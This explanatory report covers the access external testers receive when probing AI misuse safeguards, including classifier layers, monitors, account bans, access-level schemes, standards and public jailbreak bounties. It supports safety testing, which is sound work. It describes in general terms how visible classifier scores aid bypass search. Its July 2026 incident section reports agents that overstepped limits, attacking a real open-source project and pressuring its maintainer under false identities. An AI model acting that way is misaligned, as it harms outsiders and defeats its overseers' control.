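# Levels of access granted to external testers of AI misuse safeguards

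## What external testers examine and what they can be given

In external testing of misuse safeguards, an AI company allows outsiders to try to get help from its models that it prohibits. A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system, for example with building a weapon or breaking into a network. This definition follows *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

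An external tester looks for a bypass, also called a jailbreak, which is any input or sequence of inputs that gets prohibited help past the safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many or all prohibited requests in a domain, because a bypass that stops working after one answer is of little use in a long process that needs repeated interactions. Experts consulted for Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) judged that AI could add to the risk of weapons being made mostly by helping with such processes.

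A tester's findings depend a good deal on the access the developer grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A few testers have received much more, including versions of a model with the safeguards turned off.

### One request on its way through the safeguards

The safeguards around a deployed model make up its safeguard stack, and each one is a layer. Suppose a customer asks a model for help making a biological weapon. The request's route through the layers, described below, combines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own products. Neither company necessarily runs every layer in this order.

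Safeguards can vary by account, because the developer may know who is sending a request, and what that account has done in the past, before any model reads it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its Astra model, says the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. By contrast, Anthropic exempts some organisations it has vetted from certain blocks, and its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three tiers of reduced blocking for verified security professionals. Customers usually can't see these differences, so two people can type the same words and meet different safeguards without knowing it. Readers of a test result therefore need to know what kind of account the tester used.

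The input classifier comes next. A classifier is a model that judges whether an input or output is prohibited. It produces a classifier score, which the system compares with a threshold to decide whether to block the text or let it pass. To build its classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those that are prohibited, those that are permissible but close to the threat, and those that are clearly permissible. It then generated synthetic examples of each and trained language models on them.

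When a classifier stops a customer's request on Anthropic's programming interface (API), the response includes the stop reason "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. With other interventions, the user sees only a different answer. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a classifier that detects possible spam or malware and triggers extra instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behavior.

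If the request gets through, the model receives it along with the system prompt and the earlier conversation. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the user sees a refusal as ordinary prose. Some harmful requests still get past this layer. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other layers have to stop the rest.

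An output classifier scans the answer as the model generates it, and can catch harmful content that followed from an innocent-looking question. The reply may then break off partway. OpenAI warns developers that an error with the code "cyber_policy" may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also run activation classifiers, which use the model's internal numerical states.

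A monitor reviews conversations, sometimes reasoning in text, and flags or blocks prohibited ones. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a safety document released with the model in April 2026, OpenAI describes a monitor with two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The customer may notice a pause. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the answer may continue after the check or may not appear, and that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

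Anthropic also runs monitors offline, after the conversation. These can use more computing power than a real-time classifier, which improves their performance, but they cannot intervene immediately. A flag is a record that a classifier or monitor identified an interaction as prohibited. The user sees nothing when an offline monitor raises one.

In account enforcement, a developer warns, restricts or bans accounts that accumulate flags, based on patterns over days or weeks. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's application, and says it cannot currently reverse such a block. Human reviewers examine some accounts before any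 decision.

Real safeguard stacks are less orderly than this sequence. OpenAI's second-tier monitor blocks responses as they are generated, as an output classifier does. Coverage also varies by subject. When Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons, so a request about another kind of weapon would have been checked by fewer layers.

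An input counts as a bypass only if it gets help past every layer that applies to it. A tester who talks the model out of refusing has beaten one layer, but the output classifier may still block the answer. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component alone and treat the result as sufficient to judge the whole system. An end-to-end test avoids this error by testing the whole product with every layer on, as a user would encounter it. Tests of single layers are still useful, mainly for finding out which layer is weak and why.

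### Testing safeguards and testing capabilities

A capability test measures what a model could do for an unrestricted user, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the product. The two need different set-ups because safeguards are what a safeguard test studies, but they get in the way of a capability test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on a deployed product can hide how capable a model is.

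The GPT-5.5 system card reports capability testing and safeguard testing under separate headings. For capability testing, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two versions of the model, one representative of the launch and one with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. CAISI's experts used the first version and switched to the second when they met a refusal. In the test of the cyber safeguards, AISI tried to get the model to answer malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied.

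Confusing capability results with safeguard results leads to misreadings of both. A low score on a capability test may only mean that a filter was on. Failure to extract anything harmful in a safeguard test is weak evidence of good safeguards if the model could not have given useful help anyway. Safeguard testers therefore often want a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. They can compare its answers with what a bypass produces to tell whether the bypass has drawn out real help or a degraded imitation.

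Some testers work for AISI and CAISI, government bodies that have voluntary agreements with the developers and expertise in both machine learning and national security. Developers also hire specialists for red-teaming campaigns, which are attacks on the safeguards over a set period. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw, draw on a wider pool of testers. Anthropic ran one with the company HackerOne before the launch of Claude Opus 4, using a fixed set of test queries, and kept a bounty open afterwards for researchers who apply for an invitation.

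### Five kinds of access

Public-interface access is the lowest level of access, where a tester sees only the inputs, outputs and visible blocks that a customer sees. Anything beyond it is privileged access. Even the public interface reveals some information about the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's API returns the policy category behind a block. But the tester's account accumulates flags like any other account, and a ban can end the test.

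External testers can be given the classifier scores and monitor reasoning behind a verdict. For example, if the blocking threshold were 0.80, prompts scoring 0.97 and 0.81 would look identical from outside because the system would block both. A tester who could read the scores would know that the second nearly passed. A monitor that reasons in text provides similar information in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before its verdict.

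A developer can also switch individual safeguard layers on or off for the tester. It might disable the classifiers but keep the ordinary model, put a helpful-only model behind working classifiers, or keep every filter running and suspend only the bans. Anyone who reports testing "with safeguards off" therefore needs to specify which safeguards were off.

An unreleased version may contain a new model, new safeguards around an existing model, or both. Giving external testers access to it lets the developer fix weaknesses before release, but it means they are not testing the deployed configuration, which is the exact set of model version, classifiers, thresholds, prompts and enforcement rules used to serve users.

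The last kind is system prompts and design documents. These include descriptions of how the layers fit together, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed content rules that define which requests are prohibited. Reading them affects only where the tester looks first and leaves the system under test unchanged.

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each describing its work with the two government bodies. The table sets out the access described in each account. "Not stated" means only that the company did not mention it.

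| Kind of access | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI | OpenAI, to AISI | OpenAI, to CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as users meet it | Models with full safeguards | End-to-end product testing | ChatGPT Agent after release |
| Scores and monitor reasoning | Direct access to classifier scores | Chain of thought of internal safety monitors | Not stated |
| Layers on or off | Configurations from completely unprotected to fully protected; helpful-only models | Helpful-only models; selected mitigations disabled; account bans disabled; custom configurations | Not stated |
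| Unreleased versions | Safeguard prototypes, including early versions of its classifiers | Non-public safeguard prototypes | Early access to ChatGPT Agent |
| Documents | Safeguard architecture; documented vulnerabilities; safeguards reports; detailed content policy, with specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | Not stated |

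The columns are not quite comparable. Anthropic referred only to "government red-teamers", so it is unclear from its account whether both bodies got every item. OpenAI's long list covers AISI's work on biological misuse. CAISI's work with OpenAI concerned the security of an AI agent, in particular whether an attacker could hijack it rather than whether its own user could misuse it. Neither company mentioned system prompts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports the companies' accounts in general terms, acknowledging non-public tooling and safeguard details from both, but does not address each item.

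### Why "black-box" and "white-box" fit badly

Much of the writing on AI audits describes access in terms taken from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest definitions. Black-box access lets a tester design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some of its activations (internal states) or the probabilities from which it picks its next word. White-box access is full access to the weights (the numbers set in training), the activations and the gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result), along with the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

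Specialists use the terms for levels of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts access to the training procedure and source code as white-box, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much a tester can see of a single trained model, but a safeguard stack contains several models, along with parts that have no weights to inspect, such as thresholds, written rules, human reviewers and account enforcement. A tester who can read classifier scores but uses the main model through an ordinary chat window has grey-box access to the classifier and black-box access to the main model. A tester with the main model's weights has white-box access to that model but may still not know the classifier's threshold or how many flags lead to a ban.

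The ability to switch safeguards off is the hardest kind of access to classify. According to Casper and colleagues, one limitation of black-box access is that testers cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. Yet Charnock and colleagues, who use the same terms, count the ability to disable classifiers as black-box access, along with access to helpful-only models. This makes sense for capability testing, which is their subject, because someone measuring the bare model needs the filters off but still only sends inputs and reads outputs. For someone testing the filters, the same switch is a large privilege that no attacker has.

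The scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose is also hard to apply to a stack of safeguards in other places. It classes the model's raw chain of thought as black-box access and classifier responses as grey-box access, which leaves no obvious place for a monitor's chain of thought. Direct access to the classifiers appears twice, once as white-box access to the model and once as a comprehensive level of information about safety measures. The scheme's three overall access levels are based on these categories.

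*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing because its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds when the tester queries the deployed configuration, but not when the tester queries a prototype or a model with its classifiers off, even though the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs.

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For a safeguard test, that means describing access layer by layer. An invented entry might read: "pre-release version; input classifier scores visible; output classifier on, scores hidden; account bans off; content rules supplied, system prompt withheld." A reader would learn much more from this entry than from the label "grey-box".

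## Choosing the access and agreeing its terms

The access a tester needs depends on what the test should establish, so whoever arranges a test should start by writing that down. UK AISI's guide to evaluating misuse safeguards starts the same way. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the guide in five steps. A developer states the requirement its safeguards must meet, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

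A developer can take a safeguard requirement directly from its usage policy. If the policy forbids using the model for cyber attacks, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent such use. AISI recommends also stating which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Without those details the requirement is hard to test, because it doesn't specify whether the attacker has one account or fifty, or works for a vetted security firm that faces fewer blocks than other customers.

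AISI also distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, and access safeguards, which keep threat actors off the system altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. If the developer gives the tester a ready-made account, the tester skips any sign-up checks, which are access safeguards, and can't report on them.

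Third parties can gather evidence themselves or assess evidence the developer has gathered. Those who assess the developer's evidence need documents and test records, but may not need to query the model.

### From a claim to a list of access

Three invented claims show how much of the access follows from the wording.

If a developer claims that an ordinary account holder cannot get prohibited help with biological weapons, the tester should have an ordinary account on the deployed configuration, with every safeguard layer on and account bans in force. Extra privileges would make the result harder to interpret, because a tester who can read classifier scores may find a bypass that an account holder would miss. The parties must also agree how many accounts the tester may use. If the claim assumes an attacker with a single account, a ban ends the test and counts in the safeguards' favour. If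 it assumes an attacker who signs up again after each ban, the tester needs a supply of new accounts, preferably ones the developer's staff cannot recognise. If the parties want a helpful-only model to judge the extracted answers, the developer can give it to a separate grader so that the people attacking the product never see it.

A claim that the defence does not depend on any single layer requires different access. An end-to-end test cannot support it, because one very good output classifier might have stopped every attack while the other layers did nothing. The developer has to switch off each layer in turn while the tester repeats the same attacks against the rest. For example, if a stack has an input classifier, refusal training, an output classifier and a monitor, the tester needs five configurations, which are the full stack and four versions with one layer missing. The version without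 refusal training requires a helpful-only model. Claiming that the defence survives the loss of any two layers adds six more configurations, so testing time is a large part of what such claims require.

A developer might also claim that the defence holds even if its design leaks. The tester should then read the design documents, because the attacker in this case is someone who has read them, such as a former employee. Everything else should be the same as it is for a customer. Switching off a classifier would invalidate the test, because an attacker who learns how a classifier works still has to get past it. The developer has to decide how serious a leak the claim covers, since a defence that survives the leak of a system prompt may not survive the leak of a list of known weaknesses. The tester should receive the documents that such a leak would expose.

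One team can test all three claims, but it should start with the ordinary account and receive the documents and switches only afterwards, because testers cannot forget what they have read. Using separate teams avoids this problem but costs more.

### The levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for such agreements. Their taxonomy, designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

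One framework divides the information a developer can give an evaluator into four groups: training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. Each group has minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. The safety mitigations group matters most for misuse safeguards. At the minimal level, the developer gives the evaluator lists of its safeguards, the types of incident it tracks and known vulnerabilities. The substantial level adds filter thresholds, performance figures and the architecture of the filters and monitors. The comprehensive level adds direct access to the classifiers and the data behind the model's refusals, including sets of adversarial prompts.

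Three overall levels combine model access with information.

| Level | Model access | Information | Where Charnock and colleagues think it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update to an existing model, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, a deployment decision that depends on the results, or a case where privacy-preserving tools make white-box methods possible |

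The levels work less well for safeguards than for capabilities. The scheme classes switching classifiers off as black-box access and seeing their responses as grey-box access, so a developer that granted the levels in order could give testers an unfiltered model before showing them any classifier responses. As a ranking of danger, this order seems backwards, because a tester may get prohibited help directly when the classifiers are off, while visible scores do harm only if someone uses them to build a bypass.

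However, scores come from the classifiers that protect the real product, so leaked scores could help attackers get past those classifiers, whereas an unfiltered model's answers reveal little about how to do so. Because the two kinds of access carry different risks, they cannot be ranked on a single scale.

A test of the claim about a leaked design fits none of the levels, because it requires substantial information but only an ordinary customer's model access, whereas AL2 also includes grey-box access. For a safeguard test, the taxonomy's three aspects are more useful than the levels built from them. The parties can describe model access layer by layer, list the documents and state the number of days.

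The same labels already mean different things in different papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts AL1 to AL3 but places the modification of safety controls at AL2 and AL3. It also puts system prompts at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues treat the system prompt as a minimal disclosure. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" would therefore leave unclear whether the tester can read the system prompt.

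### How long the tester gets, and what the standards require

European rules come closest to setting a minimum level of access. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate dangerous capabilities and carry out adversarial testing, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into commitments for the companies that sign it. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, that includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without mitigations, which a tester would need to check that the safeguards don't depend on a single layer.

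Charnock and colleagues write that the Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes". They offer their own matching of these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and add that the standards may change. Both papers point out that the Code does not define what appropriate access means in practice. A developer and a tester could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it includes classifier scores.

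The Code is more definite about time, specifying at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues describe this figure once as appropriate for most model evaluations and once as a requirement for signatories. The first reading leaves much more room for a shorter test, so a tester who wants to hold a signatory to the figure should quote the Code's own wording in the agreement.

Actual tests have often been shorter than twenty business days. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere the same paper gives the period as one week. That is about a quarter of the twenty days at most. The comparison is rough because it covers evaluation in general, without separating out work on safeguards.

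Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed, so they use existing prompts and public benchmarks. A short test can still show that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a week without finding a bypass is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works than a month without finding one. Longer tests require more oversight from the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a longer test that the version examined differs from the one users get.

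The agreement should also say how to count the days of testing. For example, it could give testers 20 business days from their first working login, and extend that period for days lost to outages but not for days lost to account bans. Whether to extend it for bans depends on the claim the test is meant to support. It shouldn't be extended if the claim is about an attacker who would have faced the same delay.

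AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This fits well with starting from a claim, since the access required depends on what is being tested. However, the parties still have the difficult task of deciding what access is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues criticize both AEF-1 and the Code for not explaining concretely when each kind of access is necessary. They do expect standards to reduce the time that companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms.

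### What can go wrong, and the usual controls

Developers have reasons to limit access. A tester who works with the classifiers learns about weaknesses and bypasses that would help attackers if they leaked. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model for a real cyber attack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up the safeguards that make the access secure, and may have no experience of doing so. Charnock and colleagues discuss all of these concerns but think the benefits might outweigh them, because other industries manage similar risks.

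After three workshops and further consultations, involving 39 experts in all, Hurel and colleagues drew up an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps an attack but isn't its main route, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. Google supported the project. The matrix covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it may not fully apply to a body like AISI.

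In the matrix, write access to a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. For bypass risk, plain query access is rated high, and access to evaluation results or configuration details, such as system prompts, is rated medium. Evaluation results are also rated high for accidental exposure because they contain known vulnerabilities.

These ratings are an imperfect guide to decisions about safeguard tests. Those decisions depend on how much a tester's access adds to what the public can already do. Every customer has query access, so its high rating for bypasses is a poor measure of the extra risk of admitting a tester. The matrix also has no separate row for classifier scores or a monitor's reasoning, and it groups changes to safety controls with changes to the model itself. Changes to the model persist and affect everyone who uses it afterwards, but suspending a classifier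 for one tester's account affects no one else. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The closest real case among their examples is Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023. Meta gave the model's weights to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A test of misuse safeguards rarely needs the weights, so the parties can usually avoid this risk by not sharing them.

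The paper's list of controls is probably more useful than its ratings to someone drafting an agreement. To keep weaknesses from leaking, Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for storing and deleting transcripts, coordinated disclosure of findings, and a limited test window. Charnock and colleagues add rooms on the developer's premises where testers can read documents without taking them away. The controls against misuse of an unprotected model include vetting testers, matching their access to their clearance, and logging and reviewing their sessions. Testers would have to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and in return would get legal protection for good-faith research. Login credentials should expire automatically, because stolen or forgotten ones make every other risk worse. A dedicated liaison at the developer can reduce the strain on its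 staff.

Some of these controls can distort the result. If the people who run account enforcement also review the tester's sessions, they may recognise the tester's accounts and act faster than they would against a stranger. They might also repair a weakness during the test. Separation of duties, which Charnock and colleagues list as a security measure, helps here too. The staff who review the tester's logs should not operate the safeguards.

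### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

Most discussion of access risk concerns what people might do with the access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues focused on human actors and excluded cases in which the model itself misbehaves. AISI had such an incident two months later.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AI agents tried to solve a cyber security challenge on simulated networks. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet to measure the most the models could do. This was a capability test, but testers of safeguards sometimes also ask for classifiers to be switched off.

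On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

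In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in some runs a faulty prompt made them believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had no purpose-built monitoring of the evaluation while it ran. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary before.

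AISI and Anthropic published further analysis on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. So the danger depended heavily on the model as well as on the access.

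Anthropic also stated that the safeguards on its general-release models, which were off during the test, would have flagged the behaviour. This is the developer's assessment of its own safeguards, and flagging behaviour does not by itself stop it. The statement still suggests an easy precaution. The developer can turn off a classifier's ability to block but leave it producing scores, so that someone can monitor them during the test while the tester still gets the model's unfiltered answers.

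Disabling the classifiers would not have caused the incident on its own, because the agents also needed internet access and the freedom to act over many steps without supervision. A tester who only types questions into a chat window with the classifiers off creates a much smaller risk, which comes mostly from what the tester does with the answers. The parties should therefore assess which safeguards are off, which tools are available and what network access is allowed together, since terms that look safe individually may be unsafe in combination. AISI now intends to require a justification each time before it grants internet access, monitor evaluations as they run, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

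### Who decides

The developer mostly decides what access external testers get. Except where Europe's rules apply, companies usually submit to external testing voluntarily. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found wide differences between companies, with some allowing almost no outside access to unreleased models.

Such an arrangement can change quickly. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the report and added that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models.

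Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment by the time of publication. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the nearest thing to a reply, a passage from the company's launch post. Anthropic wrote that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The US government had imposed export controls on the previous generation of the model in June and later lifted them. Anthropic may therefore have had less choice than the word "declined" suggests, but the published accounts do not settle this. The British Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

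A missing AISI test leaves a gap in the evidence about a model's safeguards, but its absence is weak evidence of how good they are. The test may be missing because of export policy or a release schedule as easily as because of the safeguards themselves.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, a few days after those reports, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, several large AI companies signed a White House accord committing them to work with external auditors or evaluators. These commitments are all voluntary, and the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

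Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version shortly before release comes too late to catch problems that arise during development or in the company's own use of the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which is close to AISI's method for safeguards. But Apollo wants to know whether a model might covertly work against its developer, whereas misuse safeguards protect against the model's users.

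Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

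OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The passages he quotes from OpenAI's announcement support his argument. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is a narrower promise than employee-level access. METR, for instance, will examine one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far, and can set its own priorities within it.

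These arrangements have so far added little to what outsiders know about misuse safeguards. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Anthropic's work with SecureBio may be more relevant, because biological weapons are an important focus of Anthropic's safeguards. At the end of November 2026, anyone who needed evidence about the safeguards that customers encounter would still have had to arrange a test of them.

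Some of Apollo's terms with OpenAI would be worth copying in such a test. Apollo will publish two reports on its four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to attest. A tester of misuse safeguards will often have good reason to withhold details of a bypass, and the right to explain the effect of cuts would let it tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters.

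The agreement should also specify which employees may talk to the testers, and about what. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to be a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell testers are likely to tell them less, and written permission in advance would remove that uncertainty.

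## Testing through the public interface

Most external testers see only what a customer sees. This is enough to show that a bypass works against the whole safeguard stack, but it does little to help them work out why an attempt failed.

### What one attempt reveals

Suppose a tester sends a disguised request for help with a biological weapon and gets a notice that the product blocked it. The tester knows that a filter intervened, but usually can't tell which one.

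When one layer of safeguards blocks a request, the layers behind it remain untested. If an input classifier blocks the request, for example, the model never answers it, so the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused or whether an output classifier would have caught the answer. A tester who eventually gets past the input classifier may find several strong layers behind it or none.

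When a safeguard blocks a request, the tester can't tell how close the attempt came to succeeding. If a reworded request is blocked too, the new wording may have been much better than the old one or much worse. Models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so some failed attempts would have worked on a second try.

A tester who gets past the safeguards still has to check the model's answers, because a bypass can make the model less capable and a long, confident answer may be wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of capability by giving Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions under two attacks. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A tester with only the public interface has no unrestricted model for comparison, and has to rely on an expert or a grader supplied by the developer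 to judge the answers.

### Accounts with and without bans

People use "black-box" for two different arrangements. In one, the tester has an ordinary account, which collects flags and which the developer can restrict or ban. In the other, the developer exempts the account from bans so that the tester can keep triggering classifiers throughout the test. This exemption is privileged access because it removes account enforcement from the safeguard stack, even though it shows the tester nothing extra.

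Enforcement can affect a test on an ordinary account well before any ban. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely or apply stricter blocking to it once it reaches certain risk thresholds. A tester could therefore face stricter safeguards partway through a test without realising it, and wrongly conclude that the later attacks were weaker.

An ordinary account is better for testing whether an attacker could find a bypass before the developer stepped in. An account exempt from bans is better for testing whether the filters have a weakness at all, because a ban would cut the search short. If the parties choose an exempt account, the developer should record every flag and when it would normally have acted. Readers can then estimate how much of the result depends on the exemption, although a tester who feared a ban would probably have worked more cautiously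 from the start.

Bounty rules can make moderation flags count against an attempt without banning the tester. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". On that wording, an answer that set off moderation would not count. The published challenge in OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, which covered ChatGPT agent, required a clean chat but set no condition about moderation.

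### Anthropic's public test of February 2025

The best-documented public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by input and output classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The test had eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic has since released newer models and developed newer classifiers.

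Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours per participant. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their bypasses universal and another borderline, because it needed reworking for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two participants also got detailed answers to every question, using several separate jailbreaks.

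Anthropic offered no prize in the first two days. On 5 February, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all the levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 because it also rewarded the two successful participants who had won neither prize. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward as up to $15,000, but according to Anthropic, that was the reward in an earlier private test of a prototype.

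A chart from Anthropic shows 339 users passing the first question, which suggests that the participant count of 339 leaves out people who never got past it. If so, the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339, and every participant counted had obtained at least one answer that the system should have blocked.

Bypasses that work on only some of the questions also matter. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the private test had aimed only at a single universal jailbreak, because a partial bypass would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summed up the bounty by its one universal jailbreak, omitting the three other successful participants. A universal jailbreak is more useful in a long project, but an attacker with eight questions may be willing to use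 several bypasses to get them answered.

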